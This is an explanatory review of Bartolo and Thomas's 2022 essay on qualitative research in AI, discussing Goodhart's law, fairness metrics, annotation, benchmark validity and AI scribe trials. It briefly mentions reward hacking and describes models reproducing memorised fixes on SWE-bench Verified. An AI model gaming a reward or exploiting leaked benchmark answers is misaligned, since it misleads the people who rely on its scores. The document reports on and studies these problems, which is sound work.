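# "Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI": the 2022 essay by Louisa Bartolo and Rachel Thomas

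## The essay and Thomas's earlier argument about metrics

*Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* is an essay by Louisa Bartolo and Rachel Thomas, published on Thomas's blog on 1 June 2022. Bartolo and Thomas argue that every measurement of an AI system rests on judgments that numbers cannot settle, such as which quantity to improve, how to sort people into groups and who applies the labels. They want computer scientists to work with researchers who interview people and study them closely, both to examine those judgments and to learn how a system affects the people around it. Thomas trained as a mathematician and in 2016 co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. In 2022 she and Bartolo were both at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, where Bartolo was a doctoral candidate. According to QUT's page *Louisa Bartolo*, she had degrees in social and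 political sciences and in public policy, and was writing a thesis on the recommender systems of digital platforms. She finished it in December 2023.

Qualitative research uses interviews, observation and close reading to learn what people experience and what things mean to them. Quantitative research uses counts and measurements. A metric is a number that people use to judge or steer a system, such as the share of correct answers or the hours that users spend watching. It is usually a proxy, a measurable substitute for something people care about but cannot measure directly, as when clicks stand in for enjoyment or arrests for crime. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that developers use to score and compare AI models.

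Thomas had been writing about Goodhart's law for several years before the essay. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary quantities that had previously moved with it. In most cases, the quantities stopped tracking inflation once the banks targeted them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original formulation, which is more general: an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

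Manheim and Garrabrant sort the problems under that heading into four kinds. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives everyday examples that help distinguish them. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players, because an imperfect proxy tracks its goal less closely at the top of the range. At extremes the relationship itself can change, since very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. A teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more might award marks for questions. Students will then ask more questions but perhaps learn no more, since the questions may not have caused the learning. Finally, people sometimes cheat.

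### A measure that is the target by construction

Thomas (2019) applied the law to machine learning in a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. She and the data scientist David Uminsky expanded the post into a paper, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020). The journal *Patterns* published Thomas and Uminsky's revised version (2022) in May of that year, weeks before the essay appeared.

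Their argument starts from a textbook definition. A program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, according to a performance measure, improves with experience. So somebody has to choose the measure, and the choice has many parts: whether to give partial credit, how to weigh false alarms against misses, whether many medium errors are worse than a few large ones. In deep learning the measure goes into a cost function, which in a common form looks like this:

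$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ for the $i$th example, $y_i$ is the label treated as correct, $L$ is the penalty for the difference between them, and $R$ is a term that discourages overly complicated solutions, with weight $\lambda$. Training means adjusting $\theta$ until $J$ is small, so $J$ is always a target, whereas a central bank can monitor the money supply without targeting it. Thomas and Uminsky therefore conclude that the measure is the target by definition, and that AI heightens any risks of optimising metrics.

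The definition supports only part of the argument. Minimising $J$ does no harm where $J$ follows the goal closely, and developers routinely check a trained model on data held back from training. Goodhart described people and markets reacting to a target, whereas training examples do not react. The definition does imply that training will exploit any gap between $J$ and the goal. The size of that gap, and whether people widen it by gaming the system once it is in use, are empirical questions. Thomas and Uminsky seem to accept this, since their paper is mostly case studies and they set aside "reward hacking" (a program finding an unintended way to score) to concentrate on systems in which people and algorithms interact.

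From the cases they draw four findings:

- Any metric is just a proxy for what people really care about.
- People can game metrics, and will.
- Metrics overemphasise the short term, since clicks and quarterly earnings are easier to count than trust.
- Many online metrics record what people do in highly addictive environments.

The support for these points is uneven. Gaming is well supported. Teachers and principals in at least six American states altered students' test answers or scores after officials began to judge teachers by them, and essay-grading software that scores length and vocabulary gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish. The main case for short-termism is the American bank Wells Fargo, which took the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of lasting relationships and pressed its staff so hard that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts, but this is at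 least as much an example of gaming. The point about addictive environments relies on a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites for "dark patterns", design tricks that steer or mislead users. Such tricks are not the same as addiction, and the crawl found them on only 11.1% of the sites.

### The stroke model and the emergency departments

The most instructive case comes from Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They looked for the items in a patient's electronic record that best predict a future stroke. Several of the strongest made no medical sense, among them accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The explanation lay in the label. The data did not contain strokes, in the sense of parts of a brain losing their oxygen. They contained billing codes, and a code appears only if the patient went to a doctor, had the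 right tests and received the right diagnosis. Leaving aside codes that doctors enter by mistake, the chance of a code for a patient with record $x$ is

$$P(\text{code}\mid x) = P(\text{stroke}\mid x)\times P(\text{code}\mid \text{stroke},\, x).$$

The model had largely learned who uses health care. Someone who has had a colonoscopy probably has insurance, a doctor and the ability to take time off work, so a stroke is more likely to end up in that person's record, even though the colonoscopy presumably doesn't affect the chance of a stroke.

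Someone exposed the fault by reading the list of predictors and knowing enough medicine to find it odd. Testing on held-back data would not have exposed it, because the held-back records carry the same codes. The label was a poor stand-in for stroke before any training began, and nobody had gamed anything.

In English hospitals, by contrast, managers were under clear pressure. From 2001 the government published star ratings for health care organisations, and managers whose organisations did badly risked dismissal. One target was for patients to spend less than four hours in an emergency department. Thomas and Uminsky report that officially 90% of patients met it, while only 69% said so in a survey. Their source, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), has a slightly different official figure. It says that in 2002/03, 139 of 158 acute hospital trusts reported 90%, which is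 not quite a national average. The gap was still real, and it persisted in 2004/05, when the official level was 96% and the survey level 77%.

Bevan and Hood describe what hospitals did to meet the target. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which would help explain the gap if patients counted that wait and hospitals did not. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance, so the official figure was true only of those weeks. To meet a separate target for finding patients a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Gaming probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The National Audit Office found weak arrangements for recording time, on computer systems mostly older than the target, and patients may misremember how long they waited.

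The target did have some success. The share of patients who reported a wait under four hours rose by eight percentage points in two years, and patients, unlike hospitals, had no star rating to protect. Later research also supports this. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?*, an analysis of 374,000 hospital visits, cites several studies that found the target cut waiting times, although researchers still dispute whether patients' health improved. *New Zealand's emergency department target* cites work comparing England with Scotland and Wales, which had no such target and did not see the same improvement. Thomas and Uminsky do not discuss the evidence that the target reduced waits.

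They also use the case to show the limits of metrics, but the patient survey that contradicted the official number was itself quantitative research. It worked as a check because it came from people outside the chain of command who had no reason to flatter the hospital. The survey could not explain how the discrepancy had come about, so Bevan and Hood had to turn to inspectors' reports and to what doctors told their professional association.

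### What Thomas and Uminsky proposed

The 2020 text lists three remedies: use a slate of metrics instead of one, combine metrics with qualitative accounts, and involve a range of stakeholders, especially those the system will affect most. The version in *Patterns* adds external audits of algorithms.

Thomas and Uminsky's example of using a slate of metrics is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. They reason that several metrics are harder to game at once. The English hospitals complicate this argument, since their star ratings already drew on about 50 kinds of targets. Thomas and Uminsky could fairly reply that the government then combined these into a single score, which they warn against. Still, Bevan and Hood cite a classic economic model by Holmstrom and Milgrom in which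 incentive schemes suffer serious distortion whether they use a few good signals or many poor ones.

In the paper, Thomas and Uminsky borrow a good argument for qualitative accounts from Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist of *The New York Times*. Nobody can know in advance everything that users will experience, so nobody can choose in advance the metrics that would capture it. Using fifty metrics instead of one doesn't help if the problem is something no one thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky do rather little with this argument. Their examples are two schemes for documenting models and datasets, in which developers write down intended uses, assumptions and caveats. This may be useful, but it doesn't involve asking people about their experiences.

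### How the essay differs

Most of Bartolo and Thomas's essay concerns what interviews and similar methods have uncovered, so it develops the remedy that the paper had covered only briefly. But they want such research for a different reason, and they never mention Goodhart's law, which is about measures that were good until someone optimised for them. Bartolo and Thomas focus on the earlier decision about what to count, which affects the result whether or not anyone ever optimises for it. Their opening example, a test for racial bias, depends on how someone recorded race.

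The remedies differ too. Manheim suggests preventing gaming by keeping the metric secret, randomising it, or choosing it after the fact. These defences can protect a sound measure from manipulation by the people it measures, but they would not have helped the stroke model, whose label was wrong from the start. Although Thomas and Uminsky discuss that model in a paper about Goodhart's law, it better illustrates the later essay.

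The essay's claim is also easier to accept, but harder to draw conclusions from. Hardly anyone would deny that a person chose the metric. But qualitative research is crucial only if that choice changes the result enough to matter, and if interviews or observation find faults that a second measurement, or an expert with the data, would miss. The stroke model meets the first condition but not the second, since no interview was needed to find the fault. In the hospitals, a survey detected the problem and people's accounts explained it.

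### The case for metrics, and Thomas's position now

Thomas wrote in 2019 that she was "not opposed to metrics". She objected to overemphasizing them, and credited data with testing hypotheses and getting people beyond hunches. The case for metrics is stronger than this suggests. A government can compare 158 hospital trusts if it has the same figure for each, whereas interviews would yield 158 accounts in different terms. Once a metric works for a hundred cases, it is easy to compute for a million. It also lets people tell whether last month's change did any good. Manheim, who cites Thomas and Uminsky approvingly, holds that measurement has improved business, medicine and education. He argues that more elaborate methods for handling disputed values usually cannot replace it, because they are harder to understand and require much more expertise and managers' time. Neither the paper nor the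 essay estimates what qualitative research would cost at the scale on which companies run AI systems.

Thomas left the field in 2023 and took a master's degree in microbiology and immunology, as she recounts in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026). She has since joined Answer.AI, the company that grew out of fast.ai. Her recent writing is, if anything, firmer about metrics. In *I Don't Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child* (February 2026), she describes a meeting at which another parent asked an education entrepreneur for a dashboard of children's proficiencies. Thomas's husband, the fast.ai co-founder Jeremy Howard, objected. She comments, "Not everything that matters can or should be quantified". In 2019 she had written that many things cannot be measured. Her newer claim that some things should not be quantified goes further, and it does not depend on Goodhart's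 law, since a parent might dislike such a dashboard even if no one acted on it.

Other parts of the post are purely about Goodhart's law. Thomas grew up in Texas, where her brother's school cancelled art, music and gym classes to drill pupils for standardised tests. She also uses a metric herself, citing a fall in the share of American nine-year-olds who read for fun almost daily, from 53% in 2012 to 39% in 2022.

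Thomas explained her return that August in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026). She thinks most AI education products are terrible and criticizes them for "chasing after gameable metrics". But she also calls AI "a genuinely useful technology" and now works on a tool that lets people edit an AI's answers and decide the next step themselves. The evidence in both posts is largely her own experience and what teachers and friends have told her. This fits the essay's case for qualitative research, but it doesn't show how common the failures are.

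### A coding benchmark that failed in both ways

AI developers have since run into the same trouble with their own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each, a model is given the code of an open-source program and a report of a problem to fix, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers assigned to each. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting them and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

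Part of the problem was that the answers were in the models' training data. The tasks came from public code that many developers use for training, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included information from the release notes that announced the parameter. This resembles Goodhart's law, in that training on public code could raise scores without a matching rise in ability, even if no one deliberately gamed the test.

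The benchmark's other fault had been there from the first day and did not depend on any pressure to score well. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for, so a good programmer could fail them. The tests had originally been used to check one change by one author, and the makers of the benchmark wrongly judged that the same tests could determine whether anyone's solution was right.

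OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. In one task, according to the news site The Decoder, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

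In the earlier case, a metric did prompt the investigation. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. To find out, people had to read the tasks one at a time and argue about what a fair test would be. This is close reading, though not of a kind that humanities departments teach, and by July AI agents were doing a good share of it. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while the human engineers found 249.

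## The judgments behind categories, labels and scores

Bartolo and Thomas open with the task of testing whether a system for hiring, lending or predicting crime is racially biased. The obvious way is to compare its performance across racial groups, which requires knowing each person's group. That information might come from a census form, a police officer's guess or a stranger looking at a photograph, and these sources can disagree. There are also choices about which errors to compare and who decides what the right answers are.

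### Whose record of race

The best-known test of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, received high scores at different rates. The program's maker reanalysed the data and defended the program. Both sides relied on records from the sheriff's office, which sorted people into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists how the county had assigned people to these categories, but he did not know.

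Police forces record race in different ways. Some ask the person, some copy a state record and some rely on what an officer sees. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that one person's race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction. Official methods and categories also change over time. Until 1960, interviewers decided a person's race in the US census, and since then people have stated their own. A 1977 federal directive listed Hispanics as one of five groups. Its 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race and let people give more than one race. This is why Hanna and colleagues, whom Bartolo and Thomas quote, call such categories "unstable, contingent, and rooted in racial inequality".

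An invented example suggests how much this could matter. Take 100 people who did not reoffend, of whom 50 call themselves Black and 50 White. A program had wrongly flagged 20 of the Black people and 10 of the White people as likely to reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of such people whom the program flags:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} = \frac{20}{50} = 40\%, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{White}} = \frac{10}{50} = 20\%$$

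Now suppose that police had recorded 10 of the flagged Black people as White. The records then contain 40 Black people, 10 of them flagged, and 60 White people, 20 of them flagged:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} = \frac{10}{40} = 25\%, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{White}} = \frac{20}{60} \approx 33\%$$

The program now looks biased against White people, although no prediction has changed.

The reversal depends on the extreme assumption that every misrecorded person was flagged. If police had misrecorded 10 Black people without regard to the flags, about 4 of them would have been flagged, and the rates would be 40% and 23%. Errors like these mix the two groups, which narrows the gap but cannot reverse it unless the records are less accurate than guessing.

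There is also some reason to expect errors in the other direction. Hanna and colleagues cite Saperstein and Penner's survey finding that people who had lost a job or been in prison may "darken" themselves when asked their race. Suppose officers' records shift in the same way, so that 5 of the flagged White people appear as Black. The rates then become 45% and 11%, and the tester will exaggerate a real gap.

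The right way to record race may also depend on what is being studied. Hanna and colleagues distinguish how people identify themselves when asked openly, which box they tick on a form, what others take them to be, what they think others take them to be, and physical features such as skin colour. They suggest using self-identification to study how people vote and observed race to study discrimination. So an officer's guess may be the better record for studying how officials treat people who look Black to them, even when those people would disagree with the guess.

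Hanna and colleagues want to keep using racial data. Two other researchers had proposed replacing race with "race-like" categories that an algorithm would derive from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues call this "a grave error" because race still shapes how people treat each other. They recommend collecting several measures of race where possible and explaining the choice. They are largely asking for more measurement, and some of their best evidence is quantitative too. For example, Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race as predictors of inequality in income, housing and health, and found a different pattern with each.

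### Which errors to compare

With the groups settled, the tester still has to pick a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups. The false positive rate is only one candidate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss a lender, who could also compare the share of each group that gets a loan, or the share of good borrowers who do. These measures conflict for a simple reason. If a fraction $p$ of a group would repay, then

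$$\text{share approved} = \text{TPR}\times p + \text{FPR}\times(1-p),$$

where TPR is the approval rate among people who would repay and FPR the approval rate among people who would default. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a lender approves 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, whatever their group. If 70% of one group would repay and 50% of the other, the lender approves 62% of the first group and 50% of the second. Equal error rates have produced unequal approval rates. To equalise approvals, the lender would have to treat equally reliable borrowers from the two groups differently, or lend to more people in one group who will default.

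The choice of metric affects the borrowers. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations by Liu and colleagues in which lenders equalised approval rates and so gave many people in the poorer group loans they could not afford. In a substantial number of runs, the defaults harmed that group more than the extra loans helped it. Equalising false positive rates avoided this. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that no purely technical rule can determine which metric to use. They want assessors to ask first what fairness is for in the setting at hand, then which interpretation of fairness serves that purpose, and only then which metric captures that interpretation. This supports the essay's view that numbers cannot settle the matter. But the work they recommend is philosophy, and the evidence that makes their example persuasive comes from simulations rather than interviews with borrowers.

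Developers have often chosen metrics by habit. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) looked at 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that researchers had reported only one kind of metric for 77.2% of them. Researchers most often used accuracy, the share of correct answers. If 95% of cases belong to one class, a program can be 95% accurate by always guessing that class, without learning to tell the classes apart.

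Bartolo and Thomas turn to interviews to bring such choices into the open. They quote *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a procedure for a company's own auditors to examine a system before release. Early on, the auditors interview people close to the system's development and "pay attention to what falls outside the measurements and metrics". One of the paper's examples is a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm may break up a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Weighing these harms against each other is a value judgment, and an engineer may have made it without noticing when setting a threshold. An auditor who asks why the engineer chose that threshold has a fair chance of finding this out.

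The argument is sensible, but Raji and colleagues don't test it. They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy and two imaginary clients, and their worked example leaves out the interview transcripts. The interviews are with the people who build the system. Raji and colleagues also want outside experts and marginalised groups involved, but in a separate ethical review.

### What makes a search result good

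According to Bartolo and Thomas, Google and YouTube rely heavily on engagement to decide which pages and videos to show people. Engagement is what users do, such as clicking or watching, counted as a sign of what they want. Watch time is a weak proxy in general, and Bartolo and Thomas see two further problems. Older people may stay longer on any website, so a long visit may reflect the visitor's age more than the page's quality. What people do can also differ from what they say they want. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may wish the next day that they had gone to bed earlier. A system that learns from this behavior will offer more such videos, and the person's response will then confirm the system's estimate of what they want.

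Bartolo and Thomas acknowledge that these companies use many signals besides engagement. Google gave the people who evaluate its search results a manual, 172 pages long when the essay was written, on how to assess a website's expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, and which kinds of harmful content deserve a low rating. YouTube gives particular weight to authoritative sources on news, science and history. It has also decided not to recommend "borderline content", which is dubious but does not quite break the rules, however much people watch it. Bartolo and Thomas argue that every one of these rules contains a judgment, because somebody had to decide what expertise is, how to turn it into a score, and which content counts as borderline.

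That is true, but a qualitative judgment does not require qualitative research. A company can make such judgments in a committee, on a lawyer's advice or after surveying users about what they want. Bartolo and Thomas mention scholars who have called for using qualitative research on users' experience to design metrics. They give no example of a ranking metric that improved as a result, and they admit that outsiders can hardly tell how well the existing rules work.

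### What a majority vote removes

A program that filters hate speech learns from comments that people have marked as hateful or not. This labelling is called annotation, and developers treat the resulting labels as the "ground truth", the correct answers for training and testing. Often several people label each comment, and developers use the label the majority chose.

In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), Denton, Díaz and colleagues review research on who annotators are and why it matters. The platforms that supply annotators tend to treat them as interchangeable. Yet among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to call it abuse. Waseem found that models improved when feminist and antiracist activists helped label hate speech. Patton and colleagues studied Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. To spot signs of coming violence,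 annotators needed to know the local slang and what the gangs were doing. An annotator's background affects even the labelling of medical texts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) examines earlier choices about how developers recruit annotators, how they frame the task and what automated filters remove before a person sees anything.

The arithmetic of voting makes this worse than it may sound. Imagine that one annotator in five belongs to a group that a certain phrase insults, that all of them recognise the insult, and that nobody else does. If five annotators picked at random label each comment, the comment counts as hateful only when at least three of the five belong to the group:

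$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k}\approx 5.8\%$$

With fifteen annotators the chance falls to about 0.4%. A developer who pays for more labels to reduce noise will therefore erase the minority's view more thoroughly. Real disagreements are rarely this clear-cut, but adding labels has the same effect whenever few people can recognise something.

Denton and colleagues recommend that developers publish each annotator's label alongside the majority label, and check whether social groups disagree systematically. They allow that a developer may want annotators to set their own experience aside if the dataset is supposed to reflect a platform's written policy.

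Both recommendations can be carried out by counting. A table of labels by group would show the disagreement in the invented example, but it would not explain it. There is a good case here for talking to annotators, because without an explanation a developer cannot tell an insult that most people miss from a misunderstanding.

### A bias found by counting

*Gender Shades*, an almost entirely quantitative study by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), is the strongest evidence against a general suspicion of numbers. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

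An interview would have been a poor way to find this, since a person a program misclassifies cannot know how often it misclassifies others. Ordinary testing had not revealed it either. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark of faces, were darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 34.7% among them would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set.

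Buolamwini and Gebru also had to choose categories. They rejected race because skin colour varies widely among people who identify as Black and because racial categories differ between countries. They thought race labels suitable for data on reoffending, though Hanna and colleagues found the labels in that data obscure. Instead of race, they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge the risk of skin cancer. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as White, so the scale is coarse for everyone else, as they acknowledge. Three annotators labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. For gender, they used two categories, based on names, titles and appearance.

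Bartolo and Thomas could fairly say that every step of this involved judgment, but the judgments probably made little difference to the finding. Buolamwini and Gebru had deliberately picked countries from opposite ends of the scale, and a gap of almost 34 points would remain even if people disagreed about many of the Type III and Type IV labels. The choice of category was decisive in the invented police records and fairly harmless here, which one can check in both cases by recalculating the result with different categories.

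### Measurement theory as an alternative

The worry behind all these cases is about what social scientists call construct validity. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Social Data*, describe this as whether measurements measure what researchers think they measure. For instance, if someone estimates self-esteem from social media posts, the words people choose may instead reflect the norms of a particular website. Psychologists have worked on such problems since the 1950s, largely with statistics. Perhaps AI developers need that body of theory more than they need interviews.

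In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Most of the benchmarks' creators defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% included any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. The lack of statistical analysis plainly reflects a shortage of quantitative skill, but no statistical test can determine how to define a contested concept such as harmlessness.

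The review itself depended on reading and judgment. The experts coded each paper against a list of questions, and the lead author developed recommendations through open coding, a standard qualitative technique in which the researcher derives categories from the material. When two experts coded the same papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages above are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers examine a model's typical failures both qualitatively and quantitatively.

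Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes the statistical approach much further. Psychologists infer hidden traits from patterns in people's answers, and other researchers had applied the same technique to models' benchmark scores. Kearns found that the main "ability" they extracted mostly reflected model size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a model's abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some allowance for error. This approach fitted the data better than the psychologists' technique and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method from computer science. Kearns identified the faulty proxy and found a better one without using interviews.

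The method has a limit, however. Kearns reasons that many flawed benchmarks can still yield a good estimate, by the law of large numbers. Write a model's score on benchmark $j$ as

$$s_j = c + b + e_j,$$

where $c$ is its real ability, $e_j$ an error peculiar to that benchmark and $b$ an error common to all of them. Averaging over many benchmarks removes the $e_j$ and leaves $b$ untouched, and $b$ may come from an oversight that all the benchmarks' authors share.

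Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) give an example of such an oversight in *Position*. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, and that evaluators should separate defining a concept from building the instrument that measures it, two steps AI researchers tend to merge. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first picks the groups and lists the patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing people to animals, and only then writes instructions for annotators or trains a classifier to count the patterns. People with no technical training can debate this list, though they would struggle to critique a classifier.

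A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs. Members of the groups might notice that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an example that Wallach and colleagues seem to have taken from their own work in industry. Most of the statistical checks they describe would probably miss the omission of "inspirational". A second classifier trained on the same list would share it, and a comparison with hostile or negative text would not help, because the word is meant as praise. A comparison with users' complaints might show that something was missing, but someone would have to read the complaints to learn what.

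Wallach and colleagues say that measurement can involve both measurement theory and qualitative research. They say that developers who have no time or wish to talk to social scientists don't have to, but that it is "probably a good idea" when a concept is closely tied to people and the stakes are high. That is a more modest claim than the essay's "crucial". It also requires less, since a few conversations with disabled people might have been enough to find the missing pattern. Wallach and colleagues do not estimate how often such conversations reveal something that a careful colleague would have missed.

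## What averages and company figures leave out

To argue for small studies, Bartolo and Thomas imagine a hospital that wants to know whether AI tools make its doctors less attentive to patients. Researchers could track eye contact in a representative sample of appointments, some with AI and some without. They could also interview the doctors or the patients. Bartolo and Thomas consider all these methods valid but point out that the results might conflict. The eye-contact figures could show no significant difference overall, while some interviewees say the tool made the doctor less attentive and others say it made no difference or even helped.

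Both could be right. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 20 get 30 percentage points less eye contact when the doctor uses the tool, 20 get 30 points more, and 60 see no change. The average change is

$$\frac{20\times(-30)+20\times 30+60\times 0}{100}=0.$$

A fifth of the patients are much worse off, and anyone who reads only the average will miss them.

More statistics can partly repair this. Most trials observe each patient either with the tool or without it, so they cannot measure any one person's change, but researchers can compare how widely the two groups vary. Suppose that eye contact without the tool has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 18 points. If the gains and losses fall on patients at random, the standard deviation with the tool will be

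$$\sqrt{18^2+\frac{20\times 30^2+20\times 30^2}{100}}=\sqrt{324+360}\approx 26,$$

and a trial of reasonable size would detect the difference. Other patterns could still escape. If the 20 losers all fall from 80% to 50% and the 20 winners all rise from 50% to 80%, the two groups will contain exactly the same values, and comparing them will show nothing. The researchers would then need to know what separates losers from winners, such as age or first language, or else observe the same people both ways.

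An N-of-one trial is an experiment on one person who alternates between treatments. Bartolo and Thomas quote a paper on such trials by Matias, Pennington and Chan (2022), who say that many of people's most pressing questions concern "effects that vary for different people". *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) describes a study in which participants compared two treatments of their own choice, with two to four periods of one or two weeks on each. Pooling many such trials improves the estimate for each person. In an example from the British government's guidance page *N-of-1 study*, two participants walked significantly more on days when they monitored their steps, two others walked significantly more on days when they set themselves a goal, and one walked slightly less as the study went on.

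N-of-one trials are quantitative, however, so the complaint about averages supports better experiments as much as it supports interviews. The case for interviews is stronger when the question is why the tool affected someone, or whether eye contact was the right thing to measure. A doctor can look at a patient while thinking about something else, and a patient with an embarrassing problem may prefer a doctor who looks at the screen.

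### AI note-taking, timed and described

Researchers can now test the hypothetical with ambient scribes, programs many doctors use to listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor then corrects. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe for two months. DAX produced no clear saving. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians with Nabla cut their time on each note by 41 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla probably accounts for only about 23 seconds of the saving. Nobody could have made this correction from interviews, because doctors who got faster cannot tell how much faster they would have become without a scribe.

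The 23-second saving is an average across all visits, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of them. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly 80 seconds for each one. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that roughly 15% of the physicians assigned a scribe never used it. The trial's only evidence on attention to patients is a survey in which physicians said the scribes helped them engage better.

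*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study similar to the essay's eye-contact experiment. At Singapore General Hospital, observers sat in on 169 consultations by nine clinicians, each of whom worked one session with an AI scribe and one without. The clinicians looked directly at the patient for 69.6% of the consultation without the scribe and 77.1% with it, and eye contact rose for eight of the nine. The standard deviation was similar (18.6 points without the scribe, 17.7 with it), so the results show no sign of the wider spread in the invented example.

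This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The clinicians chose which session to use the scribe in, had someone in the room timing them, and were experienced users of a tool their own hospital had built. Of 39 patients surveyed afterwards, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. But the survey excluded patients the doctor judged unsuitable, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis, and those patients may care more than most about having the doctor's attention.

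Researchers in the Netherlands got something like the mixed result the essay had imagined. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations by 12 general practitioners, first without a scribe and then with one. Patients' questionnaires showed no significant difference on any of five scales, including communication. Most of the 48 patients interviewed had noticed no change. But some felt they had received more attention, and a few who already found it hard to talk about psychological problems thought the scribe might make it slightly harder.

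The interviews also suggest why the average didn't change. Almost all the GPs said they had barely typed while talking to patients before they had a scribe, so there was little typing for it to replace. Some used to write their notes while the patient undressed for an examination, and now they stood and waited. The GPs' limited typing may partly explain why the result differed from Singapore, where eye contact rose, but differences in specialties or tools could also explain it.

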